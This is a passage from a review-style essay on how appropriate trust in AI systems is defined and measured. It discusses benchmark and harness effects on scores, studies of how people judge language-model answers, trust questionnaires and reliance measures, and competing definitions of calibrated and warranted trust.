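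The choice of benchmark also affected whether an intervention seemed to work. One group learned from examples that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the program's prediction. Surprisingly for a warning, their trust ratings were about 6 points higher than those of a group that saw no examples. Whether the higher ratings were better calibrated depends on which benchmark is taken as the program's actual performance. The two groups differed significantly in calibration on three of the six benchmarks when the researchers used trust ratings, and on four when they used estimates of accuracy.

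In the study by Ventura and colleagues, the set of pictures explained about 6% of the variation in trust ratings, but on average about 31% of the variation in the distance between those ratings and the benchmarks. The researchers take this as a sign that participants noticed how good the predictions were. But much of the 31% could come from differences between the benchmarks themselves. If everyone had rated every picture 70 without looking, they would have been 10 points off in a set with 60% recall and 20 points off in a set with 90% recall. The set would then explain all the variation in distance.

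### Models without a single task

The skin program at least has only one task. People use a general-purpose model for legal questions, computer code and holiday plans, and there is no list of its tasks from which to calculate an average. Developers and researchers use benchmarks instead, but even a single benchmark can give very different scores for the same model.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals players must work out without instructions. People can solve all of them. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. The same model scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, a figure Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

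The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls, among other things, what the model keeps from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses in its account of an earlier model. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize also varied how much effort GPT-6 Astra put into reasoning, which produced twelve scores on the same benchmark. They ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the other.

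Companies and testers have argued over which harness is fair. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a far better result with the company's own software. ARC Prize replied that a common setup makes comparisons between companies fair. It now publishes both kinds of score, which it says measure different things.

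For a user, the relevant score is the one for the setup she has. She may get all the developer's features in the developer's own product but not in another company's product that uses the same model, and she will rarely be able to tell that any are missing. Her trust could then be right for the model as its developer tested it but much too high for the product she is using.

A system's measured performance depends on the subject as much as on the setup. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but on software engineering GPT-6 Astra scored 164 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. A programmer who went by the overall scores would have placed more trust in the model that scored lower on her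 kind of work.

Epoch has also tested models on the work its staff do. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graders applied the standards they expect of human colleagues (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In a second round in November, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, average scores were 65% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 82% for Claude Fable 5.2. The two models were roughly level on Epoch's index, so the index alone would not have predicted this gap.

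Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, give reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

Measured performance on the work tasks also depends on the standard used. The 65% is an average share of the points available. None of the six models met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task, so a manager who took 65% to mean that two in three jobs would come back ready to use would have been badly wrong. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

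### A target that moves

Even a well-chosen figure goes out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the researchers estimate how long each task takes a human and fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely about software, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

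At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year. Suppose a programmer gives an AI system jobs that would take her four hours. At first she correctly judges that it succeeds at half of them, and she keeps that estimate even though she always uses the newest model. For simplicity, the table uses an invented figure and assumes that the odds of success on such a job double whenever the horizon doubles.

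| Months later | Time horizon | Chance of success on a four-hour job | Her trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 50% | Correct |
| 3.6 | 8 hours | 67% | 17 points too low |
| 7.2 | 16 hours | 80% | 30 points too low |
| 10.8 | 32 hours | 89% | 39 points too low |

The programmer's trust was perfectly calibrated at first, but it became miscalibrated because she didn't update it when the model changed. In Lee and See's terms, it lacked temporal specificity, but their examples were machines whose performance varied with conditions, such as a receiver that lost its signal. An operator could learn those conditions once. The programmer has to keep learning because her experience with last year's model is a poor guide to this year's.

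It would also be a mistake for her to trust the system more on every task. METR also gave models tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The programmer now trusts the system too little with her code, but she may still trust it too much if she asks it which project to start next.

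The rate of change is itself uncertain, so nobody could say to within a few points how much the programmer should trust the system next spring. METR (2026) had earlier put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and noted that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set. In that version, the researchers had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

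### Decisions with no answer key

The cases discussed so far all had a correct answer, even where people disagreed about how to measure performance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that many decisions have no correct answer, and that calibrating trust makes little sense for them.

Benk and Sokol imagine a hiker who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail, in fog, with a thunderstorm approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and she takes it. The path is shorter, but it has no trees to shelter her from the rain, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Most definitions would count this decision in her favour because the tool was correct and she followed it. Benk and Sokol doubt that this shows anything about whether she decided well.

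In their view, calibration presupposes an oracle, meaning some judge of whether the AI's output is correct. There is an oracle for the length of a path, but not for which path a hiker can take without a head injury, at least when she has to choose. Waiting for the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem, because she finds out only what happened on the path she took. Similarly, a lender learns whether the people it approved repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have.

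Calibration also needs a stable reference. The path will stay the same length, but people's goals can change, and talking to an AI system can change them. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in another city. At first she cares most about the salary, but after an hour of the chatbot's questions she cares most about living near her parents. Advice to stay would be bad by her first standard and good by her second, and the system being assessed helped change her standard. Benk and Sokol complain that experiments usually avoid this problem by imposing a stability that real decisions lack.

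Their remaining requirement is a fixed frame, in which the options, possible outcomes and goals are all known. The hiker's tool offered her left or right, but she could also have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone with more experience. A study that records only whether she accepted or rejected the recommendation leaves out these other ways of handling uncertainty.

Benk and Sokol call decisions that meet these requirements small-world problems and the rest large-world problems. The distinction draws on the work of the statistician Leonard Savage. In his theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected utility, meaning the best result on average, but he thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory where people can't list what might happen.

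The best reply comes from decision theory itself. Guo and colleagues' framework, which scores people against an ideal decision-maker, suggests that calibration only needs a better formal statement. Applied to the hiker, the reply might be that the tool told her which path was shorter, when she needed to know which one to take. Suppose the left path takes two hours and the right one three, the chance of an injury is 5% on the left and 1% on the right, and she would walk an extra 100 hours to avoid being injured. If the risk of injury is counted as walking time, the left path comes to 2 + 0.05 × 100, or 7 hours, and the right to 3 + 0.01 × 100, or 4 hours. She was right to trust the tool about distance, but she should not have chosen by distance alone. This verdict would be the same if she had walked home without an accident.

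Benk and Sokol answer that such a framework works only when the decision problem is already settled. The hiker doesn't know the chance of an injury, and working out the options and probabilities was the hard part. This describes her difficulty fairly, but it doesn't defeat the reply, because their example is closer to a small world than they suggest. She can be quite vague about her values and still choose well, since the right path is better as long as she would walk more than 25 extra hours to avoid an injury. Waiting and turning back can also be added to her options.

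The woman with the job offer is a harder case for decision theory, which takes preferences as given and can't determine which of her two sets of preferences should count. Benk and Sokol also reject a stricter position, which they attribute to Hullman and colleagues, that studies without a utility-based framework should be treated as mainly descriptive. On that view, researchers could record what the woman did but not say whether she relied on the chatbot too much. Benk and Sokol object that this excludes the decisions people most want help with. They may be right, but overtrust has to be defined against some standard, and their objection doesn't provide one.

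They would rather judge the process: whether the person framed the decision to reflect her goals and chose a suitable strategy. They concede that this is difficult, and that most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful. Somebody also has to say which strategies were suitable, so the benchmark problem remains, though perhaps in an easier form, because an experienced hiker who couldn't say which path was safer could still say that it was unwise to choose one in thick fog.

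Benk and Sokol claim only that researchers apply calibration beyond its scope, not that trust is irrelevant. Large decisions usually involve smaller questions that do have answers. The chatbot may tell the woman the average rent in the new city, and her trust in that figure can be right or wrong whatever she ends up wanting.

### What people think a model knows

Factual questions meet all of Benk and Sokol's requirements. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used them to compare how often a language model was right, how confident it was and how confident people were in it. The questions had an answer key that didn't change during the experiment, and participants had to give a probability, so their trust was measured in the same unit as the model's performance.

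The study had 301 participants. In the first experiment, 122 of them each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. Some saw multiple-choice questions from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, and others saw trivia questions answered by GPT-4o-mini. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. Participants couldn't see these probabilities.

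To score calibration, the researchers sorted estimates into bands and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in band) × |average confidence in band − accuracy in band|

ECE stands for expected calibration error. If someone is 90% confident in half the answers and 60% confident in the other half, but only 60% of the first half and 50% of the second are right, the gaps between her confidence and the accuracy are 30 and 10 percentage points. Her ECE is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 10, or 20 percentage points.

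A participant can have a low calibration error without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 answered about 55% of its questions correctly, so a participant who said "55%" every time would have had almost no calibration error. The researchers therefore also calculated the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is what guessing would give, and 1 means perfect discrimination.

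| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities held much information about which answers were right, but people who read the explanations got little of it. People were also less well calibrated than the models. On the multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

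That overestimate is less solid than the gap in discrimination. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions so that the models' confidence was spread fairly evenly from low to high, which included more low-confidence answers than a random sample would have. A participant whose estimate was right for MMLU as a whole could have looked overconfident on this selection. The AUC comparison is safer because it measures people and the model on the same questions and doesn't depend on whether people's estimates were generally too high.

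In a second experiment, 179 other people saw statements such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants were more confident when the statement expressed more certainty, but also when the explanation was longer. The extra length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the statement of certainty.

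The researchers then kept only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination both improved. No group saw matched wording throughout, so the result simulates the effect of honest wording. The simulation is plausible, given how strongly people responded to the wording.

In the multiple-choice experiments, matching the wording to the model's confidence made participants' trust more appropriate, but it did not make the answers they chose themselves more accurate. Most of them didn't know the subjects well enough. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on about 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps someone who can look it up or ask an expert, but these participants could do neither.

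The models in the study are now several generations old. If people's confidence hasn't changed while the models improved, the overestimate may have shrunk or become an underestimate. The effect of length depends less on how good the model is, so it may have changed less, but the experiment can't show that.

Newer systems also do more than answer questions. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) criticises evaluations of language models' calibration for relying on classification measures such as ECE. An AI agent repeatedly decides whether to act, gather evidence, check its results or ask for help, and a score for single answers leaves out much of this. Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to file a company's accounts and gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent and it never corrects them, it will finish without a mistake only 36% of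 the time. An agent that was equally accurate at each step but checked its work could do far better. A user who expected both agents to file the accounts correctly 95% of the time would overtrust the first by 59 percentage points and might undertrust the second.

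## Turning the definitions into measurements

Even when researchers agree on how well a system performs, they have to measure how much a person trusts it. They can ask her or watch how she uses its advice. The two methods often give different results, and which result matters depends on the definition of appropriate trust the researchers use.

In 2023, Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed 96 papers, the earliest from 1992, that measured trust with questionnaires, behaviour or bodily signals. Some of the methods for correcting trust in these papers stayed the same throughout, while others adapted to the user. The methods also differed in whether they concerned what a system could do or how it worked. Wischnewski and colleagues concluded that weak measurement often made it hard to tell what these methods had achieved.

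### Questions about trust

Questionnaires suit definitions that treat trust as an attitude. One common questionnaire, the Trust in Automation scale, has six parts. *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025), which reports an experiment with a driving aid, lists them as the system's reliability and competence, how well the person understands and can predict the system, their familiarity with such systems, the developers' intentions, the person's general tendency to trust, and their overall trust.

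This range fits Lee and See's view that trust rests on performance, process and purpose, but averaging the parts can hide what a person thinks. Suppose one user of a medical chatbot gives it 5 out of 5 for competence and 1 for its developers' intentions, and another gives it 1 and 5. Both average 3, although the first believes the answers but fears for her privacy, while the second doubts the answers but has no such fear. A person's general propensity to trust would stay the same if the chatbot got worse, so including it makes the score less sensitive to the chatbot's quality.

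Short questionnaires can mix different things as well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson asked people who had received a language model's advice how far they agreed with three statements:

- "ChatGPT's advice made me more confident."
- "ChatGPT's advice seems accurate."
- "ChatGPT's advice was helpful."

Only the statement about accuracy concerns perceived performance. Wrong advice can be helpful if spotting the mistake leads someone to the right answer, and it can also make people more confident when it shouldn't.

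People do answer such questions differently. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) found that ratings of usefulness and confidence did not follow the same pattern when people used a chatbot and a dashboard. Participants were more willing to use the chatbot in several situations, but their preference shifted towards the dashboard when they were asked to choose based on confidence.

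A single rating of trust is quicker, and researchers can repeat it after every answer, but each person has to decide what "trust" means. A higher rating also isn't necessarily better. *Highlight All the Phrases* (2025) reports two experiments with 208 people in total. Participants preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase of an answer according to a factuality score, and they found the answers easier to check. To show that the colours calibrated trust, researchers would need to find that trust rose for accurate answers and fell for inaccurate ones.

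### Estimates of accuracy

Asking people how likely an AI system's answer is to be right gives a number in the same unit as the system's accuracy, so it is the natural measure for definitions that compare perceived with actual performance. But the way researchers pay participants for good estimates can distort those estimates.

Suppose a woman thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right. Researchers count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and take money from her based on how far her estimate was from the result. The table shows how much she would expect to lose on average if they use the distance or its square.

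| Estimate she gives | Simple distance | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

With the simple distance, she loses least by claiming to be certain, so the payment scheme would make her look as if she overtrusted the system. The squared distance avoids this problem because she loses least by reporting what she actually believes. Statisticians call rules with this property proper scoring rules, and Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) recommend them in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*.

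Researchers want their measurements to include other influences on estimates. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites experiments in which people trusted answers with references more, even when the references were invented or irrelevant, and in which fluent, confident writing led people to overestimate a model's reliability. These people held wrong beliefs about the system, so an estimate that reflects their error measures those beliefs correctly.

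### What people do with advice

Behaviour is the natural measure for definitions based on decisions. Researchers measure how often people's final answers agree with the AI's (agreement), how often people change their answers after seeing its advice (switching), or how far they move a numerical estimate towards that advice (the weight of advice). Benk and Sokol point out that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although these are different ideas.

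| Measure | What it suits | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Trust as a broad attitude | General propensity to trust, choice of questions |
| Single rating | Trust as an attitude | What the person takes "trust" to mean |
| Estimate of accuracy | Perceived against actual performance | How researchers pay for estimates |
| Agreement | Trust as willingness to act, accuracy of final decisions | How often she would have given the same answer anyway |
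| Switching | Appropriate reliance | Self-confidence, effort, time pressure |
| Weight of advice | Appropriate reliance on numerical advice | A habit of compromising between two numbers |
| Handing over a task | Choosing the better bet | Workload, having no alternative |

None of these measures shows whether trust is warranted unless researchers also change the system and see whether the measure changes with it.

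As Lee and See noted, workload, effort and self-confidence can change behaviour without changing trust. Behaviour also depends on how much people gain by checking. Raees and Papangelis cite work suggesting that people over-rely less when a mistake would have serious consequences, as in an email to their boss, than when they are judging the mood of a tweet. Bo and colleagues asked their participants not to consult outside sources, so someone who doubted both her own answer and the chatbot's had no other source to use.

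Different behavioural measures of reliance can also give conflicting results. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people made decisions with a language model whose answers marked where the model was uncertain. They could check the answers through links or an internet search. The finest marking, on single words or parts of words, made people agree with the model more. Coarser marking, on the relations an answer described, made them check less but did not make them agree more. Whether the coarser marking increased reliance therefore depends on whether reliance means agreeing with the model or not checking its answers.

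Neither result fits the idea that more information about uncertainty makes people more careful. Ojewale and colleagues (2026) titled their paper on visual uncertainty cues *More is not better*. Benk and Sokol cite it as an example of researchers applying trust calibration to language models that support personal, legal, medical and scientific decisions.

### When words and behaviour diverge

In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people did a writing task with a language model that answered questions about research papers. Each used both an ordinary interface and one that linked the model's claims to evidence. They reported less trust in the model with the second interface (*d* = 0.44, a small to medium effect), but did not rely on the model significantly less.

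The researchers offer three possible explanations. Learning the new interface may have left people too little time or attention to edit their text. They may have trusted the interface more but the model less, so the questionnaire and the behaviour would have reflected trust in different things. Or the interface may have raised some people's trust and lowered others'. With only 26 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest change in reliance.

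Bo and colleagues found a similar gap with many more people. Participants who often used chatbots rated the advice as more accurate, more helpful and better for their confidence, but they did not rely on it more than other participants did. But ratings can also match behaviour. In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), when a system expressed doubt in the first person, people were less confident in it and agreed with it less often.

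People may not know how much they rely on AI. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their chat histories. They looked for cases where people treated a chatbot as an all-knowing authority on subjective personal questions, such as whether to quit a job. Participants were often unaware that they did this, and were dissatisfied with their behaviour once they saw the analysis. A survey about their reliance would have missed much of it. But chat histories don't show whether people followed the advice, and subjective questions have no answer key for judging whether they should have.

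People often rely on systems they don't trust, so what they say about their trust can differ from what they do without either measure being faulty. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong diagnoses its doctors accept from a program should look at their decisions. To find out whether to teach them about the program's error rate, it needs to ask what they think the rate is.

### One experiment, several verdicts

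The experiment by Bo and colleagues shows how much a conclusion can depend on the measure. They recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, a law-school entrance test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. For each question, participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For the LSAT questions, the researchers chose advice that was equally likely to be right or wrong.

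One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw highlighting on the words the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw an argument for an answer, or the steps of a calculation, but had to work out the answer themselves.

Bo and colleagues used Schemmer and colleagues' idea of appropriate reliance, so they left out cases in which the advice matched a participant's first answer. They then divided the share of good advice that participants accepted by the share of bad advice they accepted. A ratio of 1 means participants accepted good and bad advice at the same rate. The table shows the LSAT results.

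| Advice | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio. Measuring only over-reliance would have favored highlighting and implicit answers, which significantly increased the rejection of bad advice, while the reminder narrowly missed significance. If appropriate trust means accuracy in the final decision, as it does for Wang and Yin, none of the changes made a significant difference.

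The ratio also has a weakness, because people can score well on it by ignoring nearly all advice. Suppose two people each receive 100 pieces of good advice that would correct a mistake and 100 pieces of bad advice that would cause one. The first accepts 10 good pieces and 2 bad ones, for a ratio of 5. The second accepts 90 good pieces and 30 bad ones, for a ratio of 3. The second person has the lower ratio but ends up with 160 correct answers, compared with 108 for the first.

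Bo and colleagues also broadened what counts as good self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues count only cases in which the first answer was correct. On the LSAT questions, Bo and colleagues also gave credit to participants who kept a wrong answer instead of switching to a different wrong one. They reason that people learn more by working on a question themselves. Only 36% of first answers were right, so the "bad advice rejected" column must include many participants who were wrong both before and after seeing the advice.

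Judging participants by their strategies instead of their outcomes, as Fok and Weld suggest, would change the conclusion further. Participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% of the time with advice, but they would have been right about half the time if they had always followed it. As with the leaf classifier, always following the advice was the best strategy for someone who couldn't tell good advice from bad, but much of that counts as over-reliance in the experiment.

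On the jar questions, the result depended on the cut-off for the weight of advice. People counted as relying on the advice in 79.7% of trials at a cut-off of 0.01, in 60.7% at 0.5 and in 32.7% at 0.99. Leaving the answer implicit significantly increased the rejection of bad advice, from 15% to 43% at a cut-off of 0.01 and from 39% to 55% at 0.5. At 0.99, it made no difference, but the reminder raised rejection from 68% to 79%.

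Participants' confidence showed yet another pattern on the LSAT questions, rising more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than after they made the right one. The group with the reminder did better in one respect, because members who switched to the model's answer gained less confidence when the advice was bad.

### How the experiment shapes the answer

Bo and colleagues asked participants to answer before seeing the advice, partly to make them care about the question. They thought that showing the advice immediately would produce artificially high over-reliance in online workers with no stake in the task. But they acknowledge that many chatbot users never answer first, and that doing so can itself make people think harder. The results may therefore apply better to a student who checks her homework with a chatbot than to one who has the chatbot do it.

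Payment can also lead participants to switch answers for reasons unrelated to trust. Participants could earn one bonus for a correct answer before seeing the advice and another for a correct answer afterwards. Someone torn between two options could improve her chance of earning at least one bonus by giving one option first and the other after the advice.

Participants earned only $1.28, plus an average bonus of 7 cents. Higher stakes might have made them more careful, judging by *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). The paper reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost stopped declining. They were right about a third as often as people without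 it, but nearly twice as confident.

When the researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong ones, participants asked for and followed the advice less, and their accuracy improved. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less than people without AI. An experiment that required an answer could not have detected this effect. But the questions were chosen so that the AI was always wrong. Someone who follows a usually accurate AI would do badly on them, so the experiments can't show whether people trust the AI too much in general.

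The results of a trust study can depend on whether trust is measured before or after people get feedback. In *When Should I Trust This?*, an experiment with 5,151 people, Augenstein (2026) tested how indicators of confidence and links to sources affected people's views of AI answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine. The indicators changed people's first impressions, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct, so a researcher who measured trust only after that would conclude that the indicators didn't work. Both measurements could be useful because people don't always get feedback. A gardener may find out within weeks whether the advice was good, but a patient may never know.

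Most experiments are also too short to show how trust develops. Half of Bo and colleagues' participants finished in under ten minutes. The researchers warn that their successful reminder might lose its effect as people learn to ignore it. In their survey, Wischnewski and colleagues counted 61 laboratory studies, 40 online studies and no field studies.

### When is it a mistake?

Suppose an experiment avoids all these problems and finds that people often follow wrong advice. Hullman and colleagues argue that researchers still can't call this a flaw in people's decisions unless the participants had enough information to work out, at least in principle, what the best decision was. Participants need to know the possible outcomes, the options, the score for each combination, and enough about the odds to judge how likely each outcome is given what they see. The best decision is the option *a* with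 the highest expected score:

expected score of *a* = Σ P(outcome | information) × score(*a*, outcome)

One of their examples is a study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be late. These are the scores in dollars:

| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

If *q* is the chance of a delay, booking scores 0.5 − 1.5*q* on average and not booking scores −0.5 + 1.3*q*, so booking is better when *q* is below about 36%. If the two mistakes lose the same number of points and the two correct choices gain the same number, booking is better whenever *q* is below 50%. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance of a delay should not book under the first set of scores but should book under the second. If nobody told her the scores, neither choice shows that she reasoned badly.

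She also needs to know how common delays are, just as the doctors with the screening test needed to know how common the disease was. Suppose the AI is right about 80% of late flights and 80% of on-time ones. When it predicts a delay, the chance that the flight will be late is 80% if half of all flights are late, but only 31% if one in ten is. If wrongly expecting a delay is as bad for her as wrongly expecting an on-time flight, she should follow the AI in the first case and ignore it in the second.

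Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from 2018 to 2021. In 39 of them, researchers could score participants' decisions against a correct answer, and in all 39 they drew conclusions about flaws in those decisions, such as over-reliance. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition to identify the best response, and three more did so in some conditions. Fourteen paid everyone a flat rate, so participants couldn't tell from their pay which mistakes mattered most. Yang and colleagues told participants that the leaf classifier was right 70–90% of the time, which is more than many participants are told but still only a range.

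When participants do have the information, researchers can ask what caused a poor decision. A participant may have started with the wrong idea of the odds, misread the display, failed to combine what she knew with what she saw, or chosen badly given what she believed. User A in the roof example, who knew the AI's accuracy but did not act on it, made the last kind of error.

In describing their procedure, Bo and colleagues don't mention telling participants that half of the LSAT advice would be wrong. A participant who expected ChatGPT to do better had a good reason to follow its advice. The effect of the reminder still stands, because Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that one condition changed people's behaviour more than another. By their standard, though, the experiment can't show that the people who followed bad advice made an error of judgement.

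Benk and Sokol objected that this standard excludes the decisions people most want help with. If researchers can evaluate only decisions with known scores and odds, such as those about imaginary flights, they will learn little about how people use AI.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers could make laboratory decisions more realistic by finding out what people in a profession value and building those values into an experiment. When participants bring their own knowledge, researchers can record their independent judgements and include them when calculating the best decision, as Guo and colleagues do. Leaving an experiment vague doesn't make it realistic. People may vote in a real election because it makes them feel like good citizens, but they don't have that reason to vote in a simulated one, so researchers who don't explain the rules mostly learn how participants guessed at them.

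This approach works well for a loan officer, whose employer can put a price on a default and on a lost customer. It works less well for someone like the woman with the job offer, because no earlier study could have shown which of her changing values to use. The same may be true of many of the personal questions in Cheng and colleagues' chat histories.

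## Why researchers have not agreed

Many researchers never define appropriate trust, and the others define it in different ways, so better measurement would not settle what it is.

### How far the disagreement goes

The fullest evidence comes from a systematic review by Mehrotra and colleagues, published as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024. In June 2022 they searched two databases for articles published since 2012 that used any of a dozen terms, such as "appropriate trust", "trust calibration" and "over-trust". They found 1,697 articles and kept 65.

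Mehrotra and colleagues report that 75.3% of the articles they tried to retrieve gave no definition of appropriate trust or of any related concept. They give the number 312 with this percentage but don't say what it counts. It is probably the total number of articles, because 235 out of 312 is 75.3%. If 312 were the number of articles without a definition, no total would give that percentage.

Definitions of appropriate trust varied widely across the 65 articles in the review. Sixteen articles offered a new definition, often without relating it to earlier work. The most common related terms were calibrated trust (16 articles), appropriate reliance (8) and warranted trust (6). The review may undercount appropriate reliance, which was not one of its dozen search terms, because it would have found an article on that subject only if the article also used a term on the list. The review also can't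 show how often researchers leave appropriate trust undefined, because it included only articles that defined it, at least implicitly.

Some of the disagreement is about what terms mean. Jacovi and colleagues define warranted trust as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues quote Schlicker and Langer, who use the same term for a match between what a system can do and what the user thinks it can do, which is close to what Yang and colleagues call appropriate trust. The meaning of "justified trust" is even less settled. Akula and colleagues, in one paper in the review, say users have it when they can reliably predict a model's output. Many philosophers would say users have it when they have good reasons for their trust, whether or not they can predict the output.

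### Beliefs, intentions and actions

Mehrotra and colleagues classify these terms by whether each describes a belief, an intention or an action. They illustrate the scheme with a driver called Mary, who doubts her new GPS although it works well. She plans to use it on an unfamiliar route anyway, since some guidance is better than none. Halfway there, she recognises a landmark and stops using the GPS because she still doubts it.

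| Level | What has to fit the system's trustworthiness | Terms | Mary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Her opinion of the system | Appropriate, calibrated and warranted trust | Wrong: she doubts a good GPS |
| Intention | Her plan to rely on it or not | Well-placed and responsible trust | Right: she plans to use it |
| Action | What she does | Justified trust | Wrong: she stops using it |

Mehrotra and colleagues define appropriate trust at the level of belief, as a match between how trustworthy a person believes a system is and how trustworthy it actually is. Calibrated trust is the same match, reached by correcting overtrust and undertrust over repeated use.

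The scheme's main benefit is that it allows more than one verdict on the same person. User C in the roof example underestimated the AI by 20 percentage points but made the best decisions of the three. These facts conflict only if appropriate trust requires a single verdict on both belief and action. The scheme also separates the belief and action halves of Yang and colleagues' definition.

The scheme is less successful as a guide to what the terms mean. It places justified trust under action, whereas philosophers commonly use "justified" to describe a person's reasons for trusting or how she came to trust. This placement also fits badly with Danks's definition in the review's own table, which says appropriate trust requires "justified beliefs" about the system. Suppose Mary had tossed a coin to decide whether to use the GPS. Under the scheme, her use of it would be justified because the GPS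 works, but most philosophers would call it lucky.

O'Neill reserved the term "well-placed trust" for people who understand what is on offer and are free to refuse it. In Mehrotra and colleagues' scheme, a plan needs only to suit the system's trustworthiness, so someone who understood nothing could have well-placed trust. Mehrotra and colleagues also first place warranted trust under belief but later, when discussing a study of AI in hiring, describe it as built around intentions.

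Mehrotra and colleagues count Mary's last decision as a mistake, but a driver who has just recognised where she is may lose nothing by ignoring even an excellent GPS. Whether an action is right depends on the alternatives and the stakes as well as on how trustworthy the system is. The definition of appropriate trust also needs a common unit for belief and trustworthiness, and an agreed way to measure trustworthiness. Mehrotra and colleagues accept that their framework is one of many possible ones and that it has not been tested empirically.

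### Inherited ideas

Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that definitions vary because researchers study trust in different contexts, trust has many dimensions, and academic fields approach it differently. They don't test these reasons against each other.

Differences between fields explain much of the variation in vocabulary. Researchers who study robots tend to link trust to the robot's performance, while psychologists link it to relations between people. Philosophers connect appropriate trust with epistemic responsibility, the idea that people are answerable for how they weigh evidence and form beliefs. Researchers' training also leads them to start with different questions, such as whether an operator will notice a failed sensor or whether a friend can betray you.

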